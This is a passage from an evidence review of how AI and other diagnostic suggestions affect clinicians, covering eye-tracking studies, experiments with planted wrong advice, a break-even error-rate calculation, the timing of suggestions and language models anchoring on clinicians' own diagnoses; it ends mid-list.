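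Professionals show a similar shift in mammography. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With a commercial AI system, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their total reading time barely changed, so they seem to have moved attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with the AI. But narrower coverage is dangerous when the software fails to mark a cancer, because the radiologist may not look there.

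In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers in the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. With the AI, the readers found fewer of the 14 cancers that it had missed. On those cases, their rate of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, also fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. This change is small, and the rate doesn't show which parts of the breast they neglected. Fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, though accounts differ about which. Taib and colleagues report this for healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the later journal article, reports it for the missed cancers.

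Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with chest X-rays in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. With the boxes, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image overall and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a partly similar study of colon CT scans, in which marks drew readers' attention to polyps sooner but made the reading take longer.

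The chest X-ray result is weaker evidence than the mammography one. All three radiologists read with the boxes first, so familiarity with the task may have made them quicker and less thorough in the second session. The analysis also covers only X-rays on which a box correctly marked the lesion. Still, the readers knew that the boxes were only 80% accurate, which could well have led them to check the rest of the image. Overall, the evidence is good that marks change where readers look, and moderately good that mammography readers pay less attention to unmarked areas. These studies compared marks with no marks, so they can't show whether early marks narrow the search more than late ones. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that the team behind the study of 12 radiologists is now comparing AI output that appears when a case is opened with output shown on request.

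### Anchoring on the suggested answer

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, had 19 hospital residents wear an eye tracker while diagnosing 12 written cases. Each case ended with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was right in half the cases. For example, the provisional diagnosis for a 32-year-old woman with abdominal pain who was having fertility treatment was either ovarian torsion, which was correct, or appendicitis. Two doctors had marked in advance which details of each case pointed only to the right diagnosis and which only to the wrong one.

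The suggestions strongly influenced the residents, who got 57% of cases right with a correct suggestion and 20% with an incorrect one. Using an eye tracker, Staal and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, the residents did not look longest at the details that fitted their own final diagnosis.

| Suggestion | Final diagnosis | Cases | Seconds on details pointing to the right diagnosis | Seconds on details pointing to the wrong one |
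|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Residents who misdiagnosed a case after a wrong suggestion had looked at the contrary evidence for as long as those who received the right suggestion. They seem to have read it but missed what it meant or given it too little weight. Only residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent longer on the details that mattered, by more than two seconds. The extra reading may have led them to the right diagnosis, but Staal and colleagues think it more likely that they already knew the disease better and so knew what to look for.

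Because the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, automation bias can't explain its influence. Anchoring can, but so can ordinary deference to another doctor. Every group received a suggestion, so the gap between 57% and 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The results clearly show that an early suggestion influences the answer, but anchoring is still an inferred explanation.

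The residents' confidence averaged between 64% and 67% regardless of the suggestion or whether they were right, which does not support the idea that a matching suggestion makes doctors surer. But Staal and colleagues asked about confidence only after all 12 cases, so they may have missed a brief feeling of reassurance.

### Thinking aloud about AI advice

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked physicians to say what they were thinking as they worked. The participants were 68 novices, more than half of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists. Each decided in three cases whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For the first case they had only a CT image of the lungs. For the other two they also had a table of measurements and an AI verdict of "COPD" or "NO COPD", which was right once and wrong once.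 The researchers had made up the verdicts and told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. The image and the table always pointed to the right answer.

Jussupow and colleagues sorted the transcripts into five patterns.

| Pattern | What the physician does | When it leads to error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Sees that the AI agrees and stops. Some form a view from the data first, while others take it from the AI | The shared answer is wrong |
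| Belief conformity | Disagrees with the AI and goes with whichever of the two she trusts more, without checking the data again | She trusts the wrong one |
| Self-justification | Goes back over the data behind her own view | Her first view was wrong |
| System-justification | Looks for data that would explain the AI's verdict, then either adopts the verdict or dismisses it as a fault | She adopts a wrong verdict or dismisses a right one |
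| Active consideration | Checks both her own reasoning and the AI's verdict against all the data | Seldom, according to Jussupow and colleagues |

One novice had correctly recognised COPD when she noticed that the AI's verdict differed from hers. She wondered aloud how accurate she and the tool were, wished she could ask an expert, and changed her answer without looking at the scan again. This is belief conformity and doesn't look much like anchoring, because she had reached her own view before the AI's verdict changed it. Her case wasn't unusual among the main group of 47 novices, who saw the verdict alongside the image. Of the 44 who noticed the AI's advice, which was wrong, 36 had first formed the right view but only 24 finished with the right answer, so at least 12 gave up a correct diagnosis.

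The transcripts also contain the clearest examples of reinterpreted findings. One participant saw signs of COPD and then a verdict of "NO COPD". He decided that the patient had emphysema, a milder-sounding label that let him accept both the signs and the verdict. Another participant rejected a wrong verdict, blaming it on a measurement that she thought looked odd but that had nothing wrong with it. She was right to reject the verdict, but the same reasoning would have let her dismiss good advice. These examples show that advice can change how a clinician reads a finding, but not how often this happens.

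Participants were more confident when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed, and those who deferred to the AI against their own view were the least confident. The comparison doesn't show whether agreement raised confidence or disagreement lowered it.

Jussupow and colleagues explain the patterns by what physicians monitor. A physician who is self-monitoring assesses her own reasoning and how far she can trust it, while system-monitoring means assessing the AI in the same way. The researchers attribute many wrong decisions to physicians who did only one of these, or who compared their general beliefs about themselves and the AI without returning to the data. Physicians in active consideration did both kinds of monitoring. One deliberately formed her diagnosis before looking at the AI's verdict, even though it was on the screen from the start, and went over the image several times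 before rejecting the AI's verdict.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on remarks that the researchers sorted into categories afterwards. Physicians who read lung scans well may find it easier both to check their own reasoning and the AI's and to reach the right answer, much as Staal's better-informed residents may have known where to look. Thinking aloud may also make people monitor themselves more than usual. A better test would be to prompt a random half of physicians to check both lines of reasoning.

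In a second group of 21 novices, the AI's verdict appeared only after the image and the measurements. Fewer took their view from the AI, and more ignored it when it disagreed. Experienced radiologists relied more than novices did on patterns they recognised in the image, and more often ignored the AI even when it was right. When the AI was wrong, they checked the data more than novices did, but were more likely to settle on a diagnosis that accommodated its verdict.

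## How far wrong suggestions lower diagnostic accuracy

Researchers measure how much wrong advice lowers diagnostic accuracy by planting errors in the advice and counting how often clinicians still get the case right. The size of the drop depends heavily on which baseline they use. Suppose a GP diagnoses 60% of cases correctly on her own, 80% when the software gives her the right answer, and 30% when it gives her a wrong one. Wrong answers lower her accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with working alone. A study that compares only right advice with wrong advice would report a drop of 50 points, because it would also count the 20 points she gains from right advice.

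### Right advice against wrong advice

The largest drop comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading breast images that ran here from 1 (normal) to 5 (probable cancer). The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. All ten suggestions in a training set were right, which gave them some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

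| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These gaps are far too large to be chance, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. The radiologists never read without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right by themselves, about 40 points of their gap are harm and 20 are help. If they would have got 40% right, about 20 points are harm and 40 are help. Inexperienced readers were also the most biased towards categories that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other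 two groups. In a clinic, errors in that direction would tend to cause unnecessary tests and biopsies.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether advice affects clinicians differently when they are told it comes from an AI. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

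Labeling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much they relied on it. Accuracy was lower with wrong advice under either label. Radiologists performed 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better.

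Everyone received exactly two wrong diagnoses, so Gaube and colleagues could also compare individuals. The middle row of this table follows from the other two.

| Wrong diagnoses rejected | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| One | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |

On average, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. Some of them would have made the same mistakes alone, so over-reliance was less common than these figures suggest. However, the scoring was lenient, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer even if the diagnosis she proposed instead was also wrong.

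In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) looked separately at how clinicians classify a finding and what they decide to do about it. Twenty radiology residents each read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, which ChatGPT had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Every case included a cancer risk estimate, presented as AI-generated, with a short interpretation. The estimate was correct in half of the 300 readings and off by at least 33 percentage points in the other half.

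| Correct answers | Right estimate | Wrong estimate | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category | 72.7% | 62.0% | 10.7 (−0.2 to 21.6) |
| Management, such as biopsy or follow-up | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 (6.9 to 26.5) |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees often classify a lesion independently but follow the AI when they choose what to do next. Among readings where the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident picked the right category, 19.4% had a management plan that followed the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in 4.3%. If this pattern is real, it is worrying, because the plan determines whether the patient has a biopsy, whatever category the radiologist recorded. It would also mean that studies which score only the category underestimate the harm.

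I would be a mistake to lean on it too heavily, though.

The two intervals overlap widely, so the drops may not differ. Nobody recorded what the residents would have decided without the estimate, so any change of plan is inferred. The junior residents' category accuracy also had less room to fall, because on malignant cases with a correct estimate they chose the right category only 44% of the time, compared with 92% for the right management.

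### Wrong advice against no advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured clinicians' accuracy without AI as a baseline, which these experiments did not. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused it. Two cases had no AI predictions, three had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

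The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Among those who saw only a model's predictions, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2) and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). Other clinicians also saw an explanation, which did not significantly reduce the drop caused by the biased model.

The biased model therefore lowered accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. This loss is much smaller than the 60 points in mammography, but that figure includes the benefit lost by not having a correct suggestion. Jabbour and colleagues also scored three diagnoses for each patient, so a prediction that misled a clinician about pneumonia might not affect her judgement of heart failure.

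Two small imaging studies that also had clinicians read scans without AI found larger effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

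In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, mammography readers faced the opposite error, cancers the AI had left unmarked. AuntMinnie reports that their median sensitivity on those cases fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These extra misses are omission errors. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

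### Advice that physicians chose to consult

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in a chatbot's written advice affect physicians' diagnoses of written cases. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

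| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. This again compares wrong advice with right advice, so some of the drop may come from missing the help of right advice rather than from being misled.

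The trial doesn't test unprompted suggestions, because the physicians decided for themselves whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Showing the suggestions to everyone would have exposed the other 30% to the errors, which might have made the drop in accuracy larger. But physicians who choose to consult an AI may be more willing to follow it than those shown its suggestions unprompted.

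The trial also could not test whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It shows that physicians who know chatbots make mistakes can still fail to catch particular ones.

### The break-even error rate

A system that sometimes misleads clinicians can still improve their accuracy overall if it is right often enough. Let *g* be the number of points by which a right suggestion raises accuracy, compared with no suggestion, and *l* the number by which a wrong one lowers it. If a share *e* of the suggestions are wrong, then

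net effect = (1 − *e*)*g* − *el*

The net effect is zero when *g* = *e*(*g* + *l*), so the break-even error rate is

*e* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If a right suggestion raises accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, the break-even error rate is 10 / 40, or 25%. A system that is wrong in 15% of cases would raise accuracy by 8.5 − 4.5 = 4 points, and one that is wrong in 40% would lower it by 12 − 6 = 6 points.

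The results of Jabbour and colleagues give a rough break-even rate of 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. The rate would be about 3% if the true gain and loss were at the least favourable ends of their intervals, and about 42% if they were at the most favourable ends. The calculation also simplifies by treating every prediction from the standard model as right and every prediction from the biased model as wrong.

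The break-even rate can't be calculated for Dratsch and colleagues, although their numbers are much larger. They measured the sum of *g* and *l*, about 60 points for inexperienced readers, but not *g* and *l* separately. If those readers would have scored 70% alone, the break-even rate is about 17%. If they would have scored 50%, it is about 50%. The drop alone therefore doesn't establish whether the software is worth using.

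The formula counts every mistake equally, although a missed pulmonary embolism is much worse than an unnecessary scan. It also requires the error rate for the patients in question. A system that is wrong in 10% of cases overall might be wrong in 40% for some group of patients, and harm them while improving the hospital's average accuracy. A similar point appears in an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*: deferring to a model may harm patients where it performs poorly, even if it benefits others.

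### From planted errors to real ones

Wrong suggestions made up 25% to 50% of the advice in the planted-error experiments. Sánchez says that the 30% in the mammography experiment far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. This matters a great deal for the total harm. If each wrong suggestion costs 30 points, errors in 30% of cases lower average accuracy by 9 points, but errors in 5% of cases lower it by only 1.5. (Some deployed systems do much worse than 5%. Sánchez describes a sepsis model whose alerts were false about 88% of the time.)

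A high error rate in an experiment may understate the harm that each error does in practice. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every few cases have reason to become suspicious, whereas a radiologist who has seen several hundred correct ones in a row may have stopped checking. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show whether a high rate overstates or understates the harm.

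Errors planted by researchers may also be more convincing than real ones. Gaube and colleagues supported each wrong diagnosis with false findings and asked other radiologists to confirm that the advice was plausible, whereas real software sometimes makes errors that no clinician would accept. But real software can also err on the cases clinicians find hardest. The X-rays on which wrong advice was especially harmful in that study included some with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss them even without wrong advice.

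The loss in accuracy also depends on which cases the wrong suggestions fall on. It is roughly the clinician's chance of being right alone multiplied by her rate of over-reliance, which is the share of those right answers she gives up. If researchers plant errors in cases she would get right 80% of the time, and she gives up 40% of those right answers, her accuracy on these cases falls by 32 percentage points. Real errors probably fall more often on cases that are hard for everyone. If she would get only 40% of those cases right, the same rate of over-reliance lowers her accuracy by 16 points. But she may also be less able to resist bad advice on hard cases, and if she gives up 80% of her right answers there, the loss is again 32 points.

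The use of simulated systems seems a less serious problem. Physicians in the study by Gaube and colleagues were about equally accurate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a person, so a simulated AI may be a fair substitute for a real one when clinicians first use it. But it can't reproduce what clinicians learn about a real tool's particular weaknesses from months of use.

Finally, no patient was at risk. Gaube and colleagues told participants that the eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes, and rewarded them with entry into a raffle. People might well be more careful with a real patient, and Dratsch told RSNA that users who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because some participants in the same online study got every case right, including those with wrong advice.

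The experiments give good evidence that wrong suggestions can lead clinicians into error, but they don't show how much accuracy a hospital should expect to lose. The editorial writers quoted by AuntMinnieEurope expect the time pressure that many clinicians face to compound errors from automation bias. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that the residents in their study had no time limit and no hospital workload. It is plausible that these pressures make errors worse, but the direct evidence is thin. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. Clinicians in practice also have safeguards that a vignette leaves out, such as another look at the patient, a colleague to ask or a test result that doesn't fit.

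### Experience as partial protection

More experienced clinicians generally resisted wrong suggestions better. The difference was largest among residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. With a wrong estimate, correct management fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among residents in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among those in their fourth or fifth. Each group had ten residents, and the uncertainty interval for the senior group includes a drop of about 11 points. All the senior residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so practice with breast cases may have protected them more than years in the job.

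Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists resisted bad advice more often than physicians from other specialties did. Within each group, however, none of the characteristics they measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted who would follow it.

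Experienced clinicians also have less to gain from correct suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists. A specialist can therefore have a lower break-even rate than a junior doctor, even if she is much harder to mislead. Suppose a correct suggestion raises the junior doctor's accuracy by 20 points and a wrong one lowers it by 40, while the specialist's accuracy rises by 2 or falls by 10. The break-even rate is then 33% for the junior doctor and 17% for the specialist. If the software is wrong in a quarter of cases, the junior doctor gains 5 points overall and the specialist loses 1.

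## Suggestions before or after the clinician's diagnosis in case-based trials

Three experiments with written or simulated cases compared showing suggestions before the clinician's diagnosis with showing them after it, and their results seem to conflict. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs did best when they saw a list of possible diagnoses first. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues) found that physicians did best when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in overall scores, but clinicians who saw the AI's suggestions first did better on the most practical part of the task.

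| | No suggestion | Suggestion first | Suggestion second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues (correct diagnoses) | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Yin and colleagues (accuracy and calibration) | Worst | Middle | Best |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnostic reasoning score) | 75% | 85% | 82% |

In all three, clinicians did at least as well with suggestions, whether before or after their own diagnosis, as without them. Their results conflict only in the two right-hand columns, where the differences are smaller and the evidence is weaker.

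### Early lists in general practice

In the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, 297 GPs each diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a condition more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection. The GPs read some background about each patient and then asked for any other information they wanted. A researcher on the telephone chose the matching answers and displayed them on the GPs' screens.

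A third of the GPs worked unaided. Another third saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking their first question. The researchers had produced each list by entering the patient's background and main complaint into DXplain, an existing diagnostic program, and two GPs had checked the results. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The remaining GPs entered a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the other diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. For example, the list left out costochondritis, an inflammation where the ribs join the breastbone, if the GP had checked for tenderness of the chest wall and found none. These GPs could then ask more questions or change their answers.

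The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 31% compared with no list (95% interval 3% to 66%). The late list raised them by 10%, which could be chance, since the interval runs from a 12% fall to a 37% rise. The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, or one for every six patients whom unaided GPs misdiagnosed.

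The early list may well be better than the late one, but the trial doesn't establish this, because Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each list only with no list. Dividing one odds ratio by the other (1.31 / 1.10) gives about 1.19 in favour of the early list. The three groups were the same size, so this ratio should be about as uncertain as the other two. Its interval would then be roughly 0.94 to 1.5, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

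Kostopoulou and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.91 for the early list, from a model that allowed its effect to vary with case difficulty and the GP's experience. Such a figure normally describes the effect for one reference group, here presumably the easy cases, rather than the overall benefit. They found no significant sign that the list helped more with hard cases than with easy ones.

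GPs who saw the early list didn't ask noticeably more questions or take noticeably longer. If the list helped, it probably did so by leading them to ask better questions or interpret the answers differently.

The design gave the early list some advantages that real software might not have. The list always included the right diagnosis, so GPs who used it to guide their questions were never working from only wrong answers. It was in random order, so they had no top-ranked diagnosis to anchor on. They also had to confirm that they had read it, whereas a busy doctor could ignore a list on screen. The late list also differed in content, because it left out diagnoses the GP had already ruled out.

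Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) then built an early list of possible diagnoses into a working health record and tested it with actors as patients, in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*. Thirty-four London GPs saw six patients using their usual software, and six others on a later day using the new tool. As soon as a GP typed in the reason for the visit, the screen showed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses, with the most common conditions at the top, and the order changed as the GP entered symptoms.

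| | Usual software | With the early list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Appropriate management | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Certainty (0–10) | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Symptoms and signs entered in the record | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| Tests ordered | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The differences in tests and consultation length could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. GPs became both more certain and more accurate, so their calibration did not necessarily worsen. If a certainty of 8 means 80%, they were overconfident by about 27 percentage points with their usual software and 22 with the list, though they may not have used the scale that way.

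Every GP used the tool in the second session, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Kostopoulou and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy didn't rise significantly from one patient to the next within either session. But this check is weak. In the first session, they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each successive patient (interval from a 6% fall to a 28% rise). If that trend had continued, the odds would have been about 77% higher six patients later, a larger increase than the 41% they attribute to the tool. The true trend may have been zero, but these results don't rule out a practice effect.

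The tool also got GPs to record their findings during the consultation, although most usually did this at the end. Writing down each symptom as it comes up might help a doctor even without a list. Because no GP saw the list late, the simulation supports showing a list early rather than not at all, but it can't show whether the list has to come early.

### When all the information is already there

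In the other two experiments, doctors were given the clinical information instead of having to draw it out of a patient. Yin and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud and gave them an AI's advice either with the clinical information or after they had made an initial diagnosis, while a control group received no advice. Timing significantly affected both accuracy and calibration, with late advice giving the best results and no advice the worst. The abstract of *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the difference would matter in a clinic.

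According to Yin and colleagues, the result arose because physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected roughly the opposite, that doctors would be less open to advice once they had settled on a diagnosis.

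The explanation is plausible, and it fits the think-aloud study by Jussupow and colleagues, in which fewer novices took their view from the AI when its advice came last. But physicians who get late advice must also make a complete diagnosis first. If the benefit comes from that extra work, physicians might get much of the same benefit by writing down their reasoning with the advice already on the screen.

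Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 as a chatbot instructed to analyse the case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each one. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chatbot and could read its five diagnoses and seven proposed next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of ordinary reference sources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

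The percentages in this trial are not shares of correct diagnoses. Graders marked each case out of 19 points:

| What the physician had to provide | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each one | 6 |
| Findings that oppose each one | 6 |
| The final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

AI-first physicians scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall (95% interval, −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The interval makes a 10-point advantage for either order unlikely, but AI-first could still have a smaller, useful advantage.

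On the last two rows of the table, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. These decisions would affect a patient most, so the result matters, but it is less certain than it looks. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers tested it with a simple comparison of cases. Each physician contributed several cases, and a good physician tends to do well on all of them. A comparison that ignores this usually gives an interval that is too narrow. For the overall score, however, the researchers used a model that allowed for differences between physicians.

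AI-first physicians could also gain points by copying from the chatbot. It offered five diagnoses and seven next steps where the task asked for three of each, so a physician could choose the best of them without reasoning much about the case. AI-second physicians could copy too, but they had to replace something they had already written.

### Second looks and set workflows

The 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The 10-point gain with AI-first is therefore a difference between two groups of physicians, while the 7-point gain with AI-second is a difference between two answers from the same physicians. Taking another look at the case might have improved the second answer even without AI. These physicians also knew they would get AI help, so they may have put less effort into the first answer.

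There is some evidence that these clinicians didn't reduce their effort. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had used the same cases and marking scheme a year earlier, and its unaided physicians had a median score of 74%. Another 25 physicians could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, when and how they chose. Their median was 76%, and the 2-point difference could be due to chance (−4 to 8). ChatGPT alone had a median of 92%.

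Everett and colleagues credit their better results to the structured workflow, because their AI was no more accurate on its own than the one in the earlier trial. This is plausible, since physicians with free access have to decide what to type and what to do with the reply, whereas Everett's participants pasted in the whole case and could have the chatbot compare its answer with theirs. But the two trials recruited different physicians. Everett and colleagues note that 32% of those in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in their own. If the workflow explains the improvement, having a set procedure may matter more than whether the AI or the physician goes first.

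Other studies have tested whether doctors will change an answer they have already given. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, then answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After answering each of the first two, they read a prepared response from GPT-4. For the other two, they could question ChatGPT themselves. They could then change their answers.

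Half the physicians saw a white man play the patient, and their average score rose from 47% to 65%. The other half saw a Black woman perform the same script, and their average rose from 63% to 80%. These physicians were still open to advice after committing to an initial diagnosis.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists reconsidered difficult rare-disease cases after reading an AI's answer. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI disagreed with it, individual doctors corrected it 35% to 47% of the time. The AI's first choice was right in only 57% of the cases, and the doctors sometimes adopted its mistakes.

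These results suggest that late advice can help, but they can't show that it helps as much as early advice, since nobody in these comparisons saw the advice early. Physicians in the chest pain experiment also had a lot of room to improve. Only 12% initially chose the right answer to the triage question, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The AI received a text description of a subtle change on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient would have been in the same risk category either way. Changing a multiple-choice answer is also easier than taking back a diagnosis that a GP has already given her patient.

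None of these studies had a group that reassessed its diagnoses without AI. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* shows how to include one. In that 2026 trial, physicians first diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge. They all then reassessed the cases, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and an AI. Both groups benefit from reassessing, so a difference between them can be attributed to the AI.

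### When the AI anchors on the clinician

A chatbot that answers after the clinician may already have been given the clinician's diagnosis, which can influence its answer. Everett and colleagues noticed this in their transcripts, even though they had instructed the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 29 encounters from each group, matched by case, and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. In the AI-second group, where the AI had received those diagnoses, this complete overlap occurred in 48% of encounters. In the AI-first group, the AI had seen only the case, so the researchers compared its lists with the diagnoses of physicians in the AI-second group and found complete overlap in 3%. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% of AI-second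 encounters and 24% of AI-first encounters.

The sample covers only two cases, and the 3% represents a single encounter. The researchers also chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts. Still, a difference between 14 encounters and one is hard to attribute to chance.

A clinician who gives the AI her own diagnoses risks false confirmation. Suppose the GP types "muscle strain, rib injury, anxiety" along with the facts of the case, and all three appear on the AI's list. She would naturally take this as independent agreement, but the list may partly repeat what she wrote. It might have included pulmonary embolism if she had left out her own diagnoses.

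Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this in 21 variants of eight language models, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed every case in three conditions, 20 times in each:

- with the case alone
- with a list of diagnoses and next steps drawn from the published expert discussion, including the right diagnosis
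- with a flawed version of that list, which left out the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose
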